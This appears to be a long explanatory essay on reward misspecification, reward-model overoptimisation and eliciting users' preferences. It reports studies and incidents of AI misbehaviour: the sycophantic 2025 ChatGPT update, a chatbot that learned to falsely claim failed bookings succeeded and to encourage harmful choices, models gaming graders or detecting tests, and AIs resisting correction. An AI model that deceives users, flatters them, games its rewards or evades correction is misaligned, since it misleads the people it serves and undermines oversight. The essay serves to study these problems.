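Telling the AI what raters can see helps, but not always. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't determine the answer. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so no number of ratings can show whether the user minds the command.

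The user here knows exactly what she wants. She would give better ratings if she saw the full log, and further reflection on her own values wouldn't help.

### What happens when developers optimise a learned reward

To find out how far developers can safely optimise a reward model, researchers need to know the true reward at every stage, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers to score well on a smaller model and checked how the gold model scored them.

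They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in the rating formula). The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

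If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would require picking from about 200 billion. Best-of-*n* sampling would need too much computation long before it did that much damage. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and its curve has a different form, *d*(α − β log *d*).

Larger reward models and more data both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, which can fail as a safeguard when errors are heavy-tailed, only made training stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

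The gold model gives every possible answer a fixed score, so the known-reward assumption is true by construction in this experiment. Optimisation still went wrong because the proxy was a poor copy of that complete reward. The experiment therefore supports Armstrong's worry about pushing a slightly wrong goal to the extreme, but it doesn't test whether people have a complete reward to copy.

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for the known drift towards longer answers in such training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. There is also some evidence from human judges. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*,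 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) cite a 2020 experiment in which people judged a model's summaries to be worse after too much training on a learned reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with newer models to find out how much extra ratings help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it could reach through optimisation. This peak grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, increases √(log *M*) by only about 40 per cent.

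Their theory also implies that the KL divergence developers allow as they optimise should grow in proportion to log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Doubling the divergence safely therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. This is far less discouraging than a requirement for millions of terabytes, but each further step of optimisation still needs much more data than the last.

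In one version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random errors to about a third of the labels. The peak still grew in roughly the same way, because independent errors average out. The habits of raters with no settled view wouldn't. If most of them lean towards the confident answer when they are unsure, more ratings will only reinforce the reward model's bias towards confidence. Aouad and colleagues say that human preferences still need to be tested.

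### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues gave AIs proxies that were wrong in known ways. They used four simulations: traffic control, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. Each of the nine proxies weighted the right considerations wrongly, used a poor stand-in for one of them or measured only part of the system. The team then made the AIs more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

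| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Did behaviour change suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
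| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk counted, cost of treatment left out | Yes | No |

With average speed as the proxy, the AI in the traffic simulation blocked the slip road, as it did in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's later experiment, but only when its network was above a certain size. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the motorway and slowed the others only slightly, and their results gave little warning of the blockade.

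The COVID proxy included health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before hospitals began to fill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored well on the proxy. It would also have been politically difficult, because people would have had to accept strict rules when they could see no sign of an outbreak.

In Riverraid, on the other hand, a proxy that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting worked well. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, although some AIs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Longer training could also do harm when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, because the true reward rose at first and then fell.

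Pan and colleagues report that most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so they were not obviously bad. The researchers also knew what they wanted, because they wrote the true rewards themselves and then deliberately specified them badly.

### Why OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

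OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

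Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

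OpenAI knew what it wanted, since its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but it specified the reward badly. It is less clear whether users knew what they wanted. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for her business plan may know that she wants honest advice and not realise that the praise is flattery. Or she may never have decided how much honesty she wants when the truth is unwelcome, in which case her thumbs-up reflects only a partial preference, about one pleasant reply. The rating would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help in both cases, because people often judge a conversation differently once they have lived with the results.

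*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already there before training on preferences began. It tested the models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training, to see whether they gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions or protected a user's self-image. Researchers often blame human ratings for sycophancy in general, with some support. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work in which developers' preference data rewarded answers that protect a user's self-image.

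On all three tests, models that had only learned to imitate example answers were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five. On the self-image test, learning from examples had already raised scores from 41–53 per cent to 75–84 per cent. So the examples developers choose may affect sycophancy more than raters' confusion about what they want.

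The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues studied models that learned from prepared comparisons, while OpenAI added a live signal from ordinary users and weakened another signal that had opposed it.

### What models learn from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns mainly from users' approval. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings its replies had received. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

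The scenarios differ in what the simulated users know. In one, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. These users knew what they wanted but couldn't see that the booking had failed.

In another experiment, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward it for agreeing. Even when Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users respond this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

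The scenario that comes closest to testing the known-reward assumption involves users who can't decide whether to try something risky, such as smoking for the first time. The simulation assumes that those who go ahead enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Their later approval counted in training as evidence of what they had wanted all along, although they had been undecided and the chatbot had influenced their decision. This is the same problem as in the example of the man who comes to like heroin after an AI gives him some, but here it occurred in a trained model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is unrealistic. It shows how training on undecided people's ratings can change a chatbot's behavior, but not how often real users are undecided or how easily a chatbot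 could sway them.

Safeguards helped only partly. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead. The trained models often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

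### Does the problem grow with capability?

Pan and colleagues found that more capable AIs often scored worse on the true reward. Gao and colleagues found almost no such effect when they compared chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost as wide. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites another result that favours the optimists: a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when both were trained directly on comparisons.

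The difference may lie in what the AIs could do. Gao and colleagues' chatbots wrote single answers, so a larger model that moved the same distance from its starting point had little chance to discover an entirely new strategy. Pan and colleagues' AIs controlled cars and public policy over many steps, and more skilled AIs could find options such as parking a car on the slip road. If this is right, results from chatbots that only answer questions are weak evidence about AI agents that carry out long tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a shift beyond learning only isolated tricks as models grow and training becomes stricter.

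*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano began his Hinton Lectures talk in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the underlying worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

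The problem is worse when a model can detect that it is being tested, because good test results are then weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can already become aware of being tested and adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

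This warning is a forecast that goes far beyond what experiments on small models and simulated users can establish. Those experiments also don't show how often today's strongest systems exploit their rewards. The warning doesn't depend on people being confused about what they want. A programmer who wants working code knows what she wants. If a model learns to pass her tests without making the code work, it has exploited a badly specified reward or her inability to check everything.

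In *Paul Christiano*, a summary of an interview published the same month, Patel (2026) writes that Christiano thinks fixing exploits and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent AI under control.

### When reward errors do no harm

Most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its proxy by doing something its designers didn't want, have been benign. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges this despite its bleak theorems, and adds that designers can typically fix the problem by changing the objective. Pan and colleagues mention an AI that learned to hit the ball back and forth in the video game Pong instead of winning the point. Even the ChatGPT update, on a service with 500 million weekly users, lasted only a few days. In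 these cases people noticed the fault and could reverse it, which the user with the hidden installation error could not have done.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which regularly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

Some errors in a reward don't need fixing at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, the main way of training language models with rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives an answer is

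*p* × (*r* − *V*),

where *p* is the answer's current probability, *r* is its reward and *V* is the average reward of the model's answers. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above average, but a rare answer gets only a weak push, however good it is.

Suppose a model gives a poor answer worth 0 with probability 0.69, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with probability 0.3, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 0.01. The average is 0.16. The push training gives each above-average answer is its probability times the amount by which its value exceeds that average. This is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one, so training at first strongly favours the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

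Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, so the mediocre answer becomes slightly less likely and only the excellent one becomes more likely. The model reaches the best answer faster with this faulty reward than it would with the true one. For the same reason, partial credit can slow a model's learning if the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

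Reward errors can also be harmless because they concern answers that the model being trained would hardly ever give, or because the mistaken reward is still too low to steer the model toward those answers. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers correctly, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues designed measures that give harmful mistakes more weight. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

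These results compare a proxy with a complete true reward, so they can't show whether people have such a reward. They do weaken the argument that any gap between the two must lead to harm. However, the theorem guarantees that misjudging a rare answer is safe only if the answer's starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. With the simplest choice of constants, each extra unit of time reduces the threshold by a factor of about 22,000. An error may stay harmless for longer than the theorem guarantees, but developers who reuse a proxy for a much longer training run can't rely on its record in a short one.

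## What can an AI do instead of assuming that people already know?

When someone says she wants money, an AI can ask whether she would want to be rich but despised and unable to buy anything, instead of asking whether she is sure. Armstrong suggests this approach in *Learning known information when the information is not*.

### Asking about cases where familiar things come apart

Such a question can stop even the trusting AI in the earlier calculation from acting. After two answers of "Money", the trusting AI was 96 per cent sure that she wanted nothing else, and the wary AI was 28 per cent sure. Suppose both AIs think that someone who wants only money would accept the despised life nine times in ten, and that anyone else would accept it one time in fifty. If she refuses it, the trusting AI's confidence falls to 71 per cent and the wary AI's to 4 per cent. With a penalty of 10 for a mistake,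 acting is now worth −2.2 to the trusting AI, so it holds back.

Before she answered, the question was worth about 0.30 by the trusting AI's own estimate, so the AI should ask if asking takes little effort. The hard part is thinking of the question. If money usually brings ten other things, an AI can ask ten questions, each about losing one of them. But she may be willing to lose respect or free choice and not both, which those questions would miss, and there are 1,024 combinations of present and missing things.

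Armstrong also wanted to limit how much the questions change the person. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as an email or a friend's question, that makes someone call up a mental model and pass judgement within it, even silently. Armstrong considers how she would react to each possible intervention if it came first in a given period, such as a week, so that no earlier question has influenced her. A "one-step" hypothetical may raise something she has never considered, like a philosopher's thought experiment, but it goes only one step from her ordinary thinking. A long discussion would give the AI more power to alter her values.

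Nobody could carry this out literally, since only one question can come first, so the AI would have to estimate most of her reactions. A commenter worried that someone might answer a strange question at random and then stick to the answer to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that this later rationalising doesn't matter, because nobody will actually ask most of the questions.

That reply deals with the lasting effect on her, but the question may still create the preference, because a predicted reaction depends on the wording of the imagined question just as a real reaction depends on the wording of a real one. Armstrong treats the pattern of contradictory answers as information. Prediction saves her time, but the AI needs an accurate human model, and nobody can check the model's accuracy without some real answers.

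### Combining the answers into one goal

Armstrong's next step is to turn the judgements into a single utility function. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the AI sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down, and each finished level changes how it handles the next. The top level contains preferences about how to combine preferences, such as a philosopher's wish for simple principles. The next contains preferences about other preferences, such as wanting to care less about money. The bottom level contains ordinary preferences about the world and oneself.

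Within a level, the AI groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover all possible worlds. It then puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, weighting each by its strength. It gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs. The first scores 8 for money and 3 for time with friends, and the second scores 5 and 6. (The numbers are invented.) If money has a weight of 3 and friends a weight of 2, the first job has the higher total, 30 to 27. But she also wishes she cared less about money, and that wish halves money's weight to 1.5. The second job now has the higher total, 19.5 to 18. Armstrong expects weighted sums like these to produce compromises even between opposed desires. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

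Several steps remain unsolved. Wei Dai's doubt about extending preferences to all possible worlds applies to the grouping step, and the common scale requires a rate of exchange between preferences that some people may not have. Some preferences also apply to themselves, such as "simple preferences should count for less", which is itself simple and so lowers its own weight.

People also tend to reject values that someone else announces to them, as when an AI says "This is what you really prefer". Armstrong suggested involving the person in constructing the account of her values, and added that if the result seemed safe enough, people might even want the AI to manipulate her subtly towards accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The objection is strong, because the short questions were meant to prevent this kind of influence.

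Even a perfect synthesis would describe one person's values at one time. If she is cruel, the synthesised values will be cruel too. Armstrong had only tentative ideas about how her values could continue to develop afterwards. In 2019 he gave this route to safe AI a little over a 10 per cent chance of success.

### Revising the goal as the world changes

A person can also give the AI a partial goal and change it later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this remedy using the same model in which they proved that an incomplete proxy eventually does harm. At regular intervals, the human looks at what has happened and either sends a new proxy reward or switches the AI off.

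This guarantees nothing without further conditions. The AI might gain 0.01 units of money by destroying 100 units of friendship, which still counts as progress on the proxy. Against the worst such AI, the human's best plan is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which may take resources from things the proxy omits but never wastes any. The human should build the proxy from the things with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where the next unit of resources would do her the most good. Theorem 3 then guarantees that, near the current state, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases her true reward.

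In the money example, the person starts with 10 units of money and 90 of friendship, so another unit of money is worth nine times as much to her as another unit of friendship. She tells the AI to pursue money and keeps checking whether more money is still worth more than more friendship. At 50 units of each, another unit of either is worth the same, so she tells the AI to stop. Her reward has risen from 6.80 to 7.82, the highest possible, though the same proxy would have ruined her if nobody had revised it.

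This works only if the AI doesn't move too far between her checks. If it moves 30 units of effort between checks, she finds 40 units of money at the first check and lets it continue, then finds 70 at the second. Her reward is then 7.65, so the overshoot has reduced it only slightly. If it moves 85 units between checks, she finds 95 units of money at the first check and her reward is 6.16, which is lower than when she began. By Proposition 4, the distance the AI can cover between two checks must stay inside the region where Theorem 3 applies. An AI that works ten times as fast therefore needs a supervisor who checks ten times as often, but loneliness may take months to become noticeable.

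The AI must also leave the person able to change its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process unriggable if the AI can't push it towards the reward it prefers. If the AI's goal is a proxy that the person can revise, the process of revising it must be unriggable too.

Proposition 2 covers a different safeguard, in which the AI holds everything outside the proxy at its present level. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the AI may be unable to make any. If friendship must stay at 90 and all 100 units of effort are in use, the AI can't give her any more money. With 20 spare units, it could raise money to 30 and her reward to 7.90.

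Revision alone can also stop short of the best outcome. Suppose she has 120 units of effort to divide between money, friendship and health, and her reward is the sum of their logarithms. An AI told to raise money might take effort from friendship until she has 35 units of each, with 50 of health. Moving effort from health to money would still help, but improvement is no longer guaranteed, because the AI might take the next unit from friendship instead.

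Proposition 5 combines the two safeguards. At each check, the human puts the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one into the proxy, and the AI holds the rest fixed.

| What the AI may change | Money | Friendship | Health | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 60 | 50 | 10.31 |
| Money and friendship | 35 | 35 | 50 | 11.02 |
| Money and health | 42.5 | 35 | 42.5 | 11.05 |
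| Money and friendship | 38.75 | 38.75 | 42.5 | 11.06 |
| Best possible | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11.07 |

The process converges to the best outcome as long as her reward and the cost of resources follow the usual curves, with no increasing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that both safeguards are hard to build. An AI can't easily avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

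With this remedy, someone with partial preferences only has to know what she would like more of now and what she could spare, without scoring distant worlds. People make that kind of judgement reliably in familiar situations. But she also has to notice what is running low, and at the check she may not look for something she has always taken for granted.

### Reading a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should consider which situations the designer of a reward function had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

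In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as an observation. It assumes that the probability of Alice writing a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

where β measures how good a designer she is. Alice's training maps contained no lava. A proxy that punished lava, one that ignored it and one that rewarded it would all have produced the same behaviour there, so her choice between them reveals nothing about what she thinks of lava. The robot becomes uncertain about exactly the thing she overlooked.

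A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps. The robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 10, 0 or −10 points. Lava is then worth 0 on average, so the robot expects to lose 4 points on the direct route and 8 on the detour, and it takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst reward function it thinks possible. It could then lose 14 points on the direct route, so it takes the detour.

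They tested this in 2017 on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The robot entered lava far less often with inverse reward design than with literal obedience. Inverse reward design also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava. This is the same problem as the happy face and the word "happy". The robot preferred cases where the two signals still agreed, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

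The method did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because lava then often looked like something familiar. It worked best when the planner compared each route with typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

The main drawback is that the robot misses opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution that keeps it out of lava would keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. They hoped that the robot could instead use its uncertainty to decide when to go back and ask the designer.

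*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) later let designers write a separate reward for each environment and combined these as evidence about one true reward, which made the job easier and the results better. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer questions, but it still assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". Inverse reward design keeps a weaker form of the known-reward assumption, because Alice must recognise good behaviour on the maps she tests. If she has no settled view about lava, the robot can still be right to avoid it, but she may form her answer to a follow-up question on the spot.

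### Keeping options open until the goal is clearer

Corrections can come too late. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was badly specified. Even if the designers fix the reward immediately, the equipment stays broken.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as an assistance game with a delay. The AI starts with a probability distribution over rewards and learns nothing more until the human reveals the true one, at a random time. They prove that the best policy until then balances two things: the reward the AI can expect meanwhile, and its ability to do well under whatever reward the human reveals. If she has the same chance *p* of revealing it on every turn, the AI should score each state *s* as

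(1 − *p*) × *R̄*(*s*) + *p* × *V̄*(*s*).

*R̄*(*s*) is the average reward of being in state *s*, across all the rewards she might have. *V̄*(*s*) is the average of the best total the AI could achieve from *s* if it knew the reward. The AI also discounts later turns more heavily, by a factor of (1 − *p*)γ per turn.

A gardening robot could fell some old trees to make a patio. The patio would give an average reward of 1 per turn and leave a reward of 10 achievable later. Keeping the trees would give an average of 0.5 per turn and leave 20 achievable, since the robot could still fell them another day. If the owner has a 10 per cent chance per turn of saying what she wants, keeping the trees scores 2.45 and the patio 1.9, so the robot waits. If the chance is 1 per cent, the patio scores 1.09 and the trees 0.70, so the robot builds the patio. An AI that expects to wait a long time for instructions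 therefore has little reason to keep options open.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In one, a robot can reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, but the crate can't be moved out again. In the other, the robot has to avoid bumping into a person who walks back and forth. A cautious robot lost reward whenever an action, compared with doing nothing, changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals. The researchers then revealed a new "true" reward halfway through each 20-step run and compared the cautious robot with an ordinary one.

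Across 1,000 random rewards, the cautious robot did better 78 per cent of the time in the crate world but only 49 per cent of the time in the world with the person. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differed. When the true reward penalised the side effect, the cautious robot was ahead by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second. When the true reward favoured the side effect, it was behind by only 2 and 20 points. The random goals made the robot careful even though they contained no information about what people wanted.

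Preserving options can be dangerous, because the options in the theorem belong to the AI. Turner and colleagues warn that, to keep pursuing its present objective, an AI that shares an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it. Turner's thesis proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the AI running and its options open. The cautious robot's penalty is safer in this respect because it applies to gains in ability as well as losses.

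In this model, the human eventually reveals her complete reward in a single message. This is the strongest form of the known-reward assumption, but it requires her to know her reward only by the time she sends the message. The mathematics is the same if she works out what she wants while the AI waits, as long as nothing the AI does in the meantime influences her conclusion. Waiting therefore suits someone who is still finding out what she wants, but it is of little use to someone who can find out only by trying what the AI might bring her.

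### Helping people find out what they want

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models had to summarise texts to suit a simulated user's hidden preferences. Success rates often approached 100 per cent when the user commented freely on the drafts, but were much lower when the user waited for the models to ask questions. The paper treats the free-comment setup as unrealistic because real users rarely stay that engaged or know their own preferences that well.

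Questions also fail when the person has no answer yet. Someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the height of the ridges on the sole, can't say what depth she wants. Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test around this difficulty. Their simulated customers can state some preferences when asked, recognise others only after seeing examples, and form the rest only after an explanation. A model has five turns of conversation to learn what the customer wants, then recommends five items from a catalogue of clothes, films or books. It succeeds if the customer picks the one item that matches all her preferences.

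Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it was given a customer's full list of preferences at the outset, but 27.6 per cent of the time after a conversation with a customer who was still forming them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when customers already knew what they wanted and questions alone could bring out every preference. Its success rate fell by about half, to 27.7 per cent, when some preferences required examples or explanations.

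The transcripts contain a possible reason for this. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and it used a fifth of all its questions to confirm things customers had already said. None of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features. They showed examples, but described them mostly in terms of what the customer had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Access to the customers' purchase history hardly helped. Newer models may do better, but an AI can easily correct this fault by telling people about things they haven't asked for.

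Kim and colleagues trained a model to help users discover what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific. She might want a poem about an animal, then realise that it should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat. She can't ask for a cat before she has discovered that she wants a pet. The model earns a point for each wish it helps her discover and loses up to a point for long replies.

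Instructing a model to help people discover what they want had mixed results. Llama asked clarifying questions and helped users discover less than before, while Qwen offered concrete options and improved. In creative writing, training raised Qwen's discovery score from 39.0 to 45.2 and shortened its replies by about a third. But no version's final work met more than 39 per cent of users' specific requirements, even excluding those that every model failed.

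Some tools work without conversation. *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers visible controls for qualities such as directness or warmth, on the principle that people find it easier to recognise a preference than to name one.

None of this shows whether an assistant uncovers a preference or creates it. Saracay and colleagues give each simulated customer a fixed target item, so their test can't detect a model that talks someone into wanting a different sweater. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person who starts with no direction may form her wishes entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over them. But their simulated user can discover only wishes already in the tree.

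Some writers in their study said that the trained model had "anticipated" their thoughts. They could have had that impression whether the model found an idea they were already close to or gave them one they then adopted. Reversals were rare in the study, but that doesn't show which happened, because people also tend to stay with the first good option they see. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people find it especially hard to move away from polished drafts. Showing a person several rough options early on should therefore leave them freer to change direction than showing them one finished essay.

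### When is asking not worth it?

People differ in how much exploration and questioning they want. In *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System* (2025), 139 people tried two scripted dialogues with a recommender system. Those who preferred the exploratory dialogue tended to find it more enjoyable, useful and novel, and the participants fell into five groups with different tastes. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to being questioned seemed to vary more between people than between tasks, and that people began to form preferences about how a system should ask. Its three-day follow-up had only three participants. If the pattern holds, an assistant should learn how many questions each person tolerates instead of following one rule for each kind of task.

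Some writers in Kim and colleagues' study complained that the model, when instructed to explore, "wasted time" before it started work. Others found the trained model's options overwhelming, and one said that this model had deleted an idea it was supposed to adjust.

Time is the easiest cost to calculate. An assistant should ask if

*a* × *p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that its best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a mistake, *a* is the chance that asking would prevent the mistake, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that someone wants a formal email, and a question takes her 15 seconds. If a wrong draft takes her a minute to fix, a question that always worked would save six seconds on average, so the assistant should just write the draft. Her reaction to the draft will tell it more than her answer would have.

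If the assistant is about to send the email to 2,000 customers, and the wrong tone would mean an hour of apologies, asking the user about tone first saves six minutes on average and is well worth doing. But if she has never thought about tone, and asking would help only one time in thirty, the question takes 15 seconds and saves only 12 on average. Two short drafts side by side would probably help her more.

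A question's influence on the answer is harder to put into the formula. A leading question about an email does little damage, but a long series of questions about whether to leave a job or a marriage could change the decision it was meant to clarify. An assistant can test for this by asking a user about the same choice in different words. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong expects people's answers about heroin to change with the wording. If the user's answers change this way, asking again will mostly measure the effect of the wording. The assistant would do better to tell her that her answers conflict, leave the decision to her, and in the meantime do only things she can undo.
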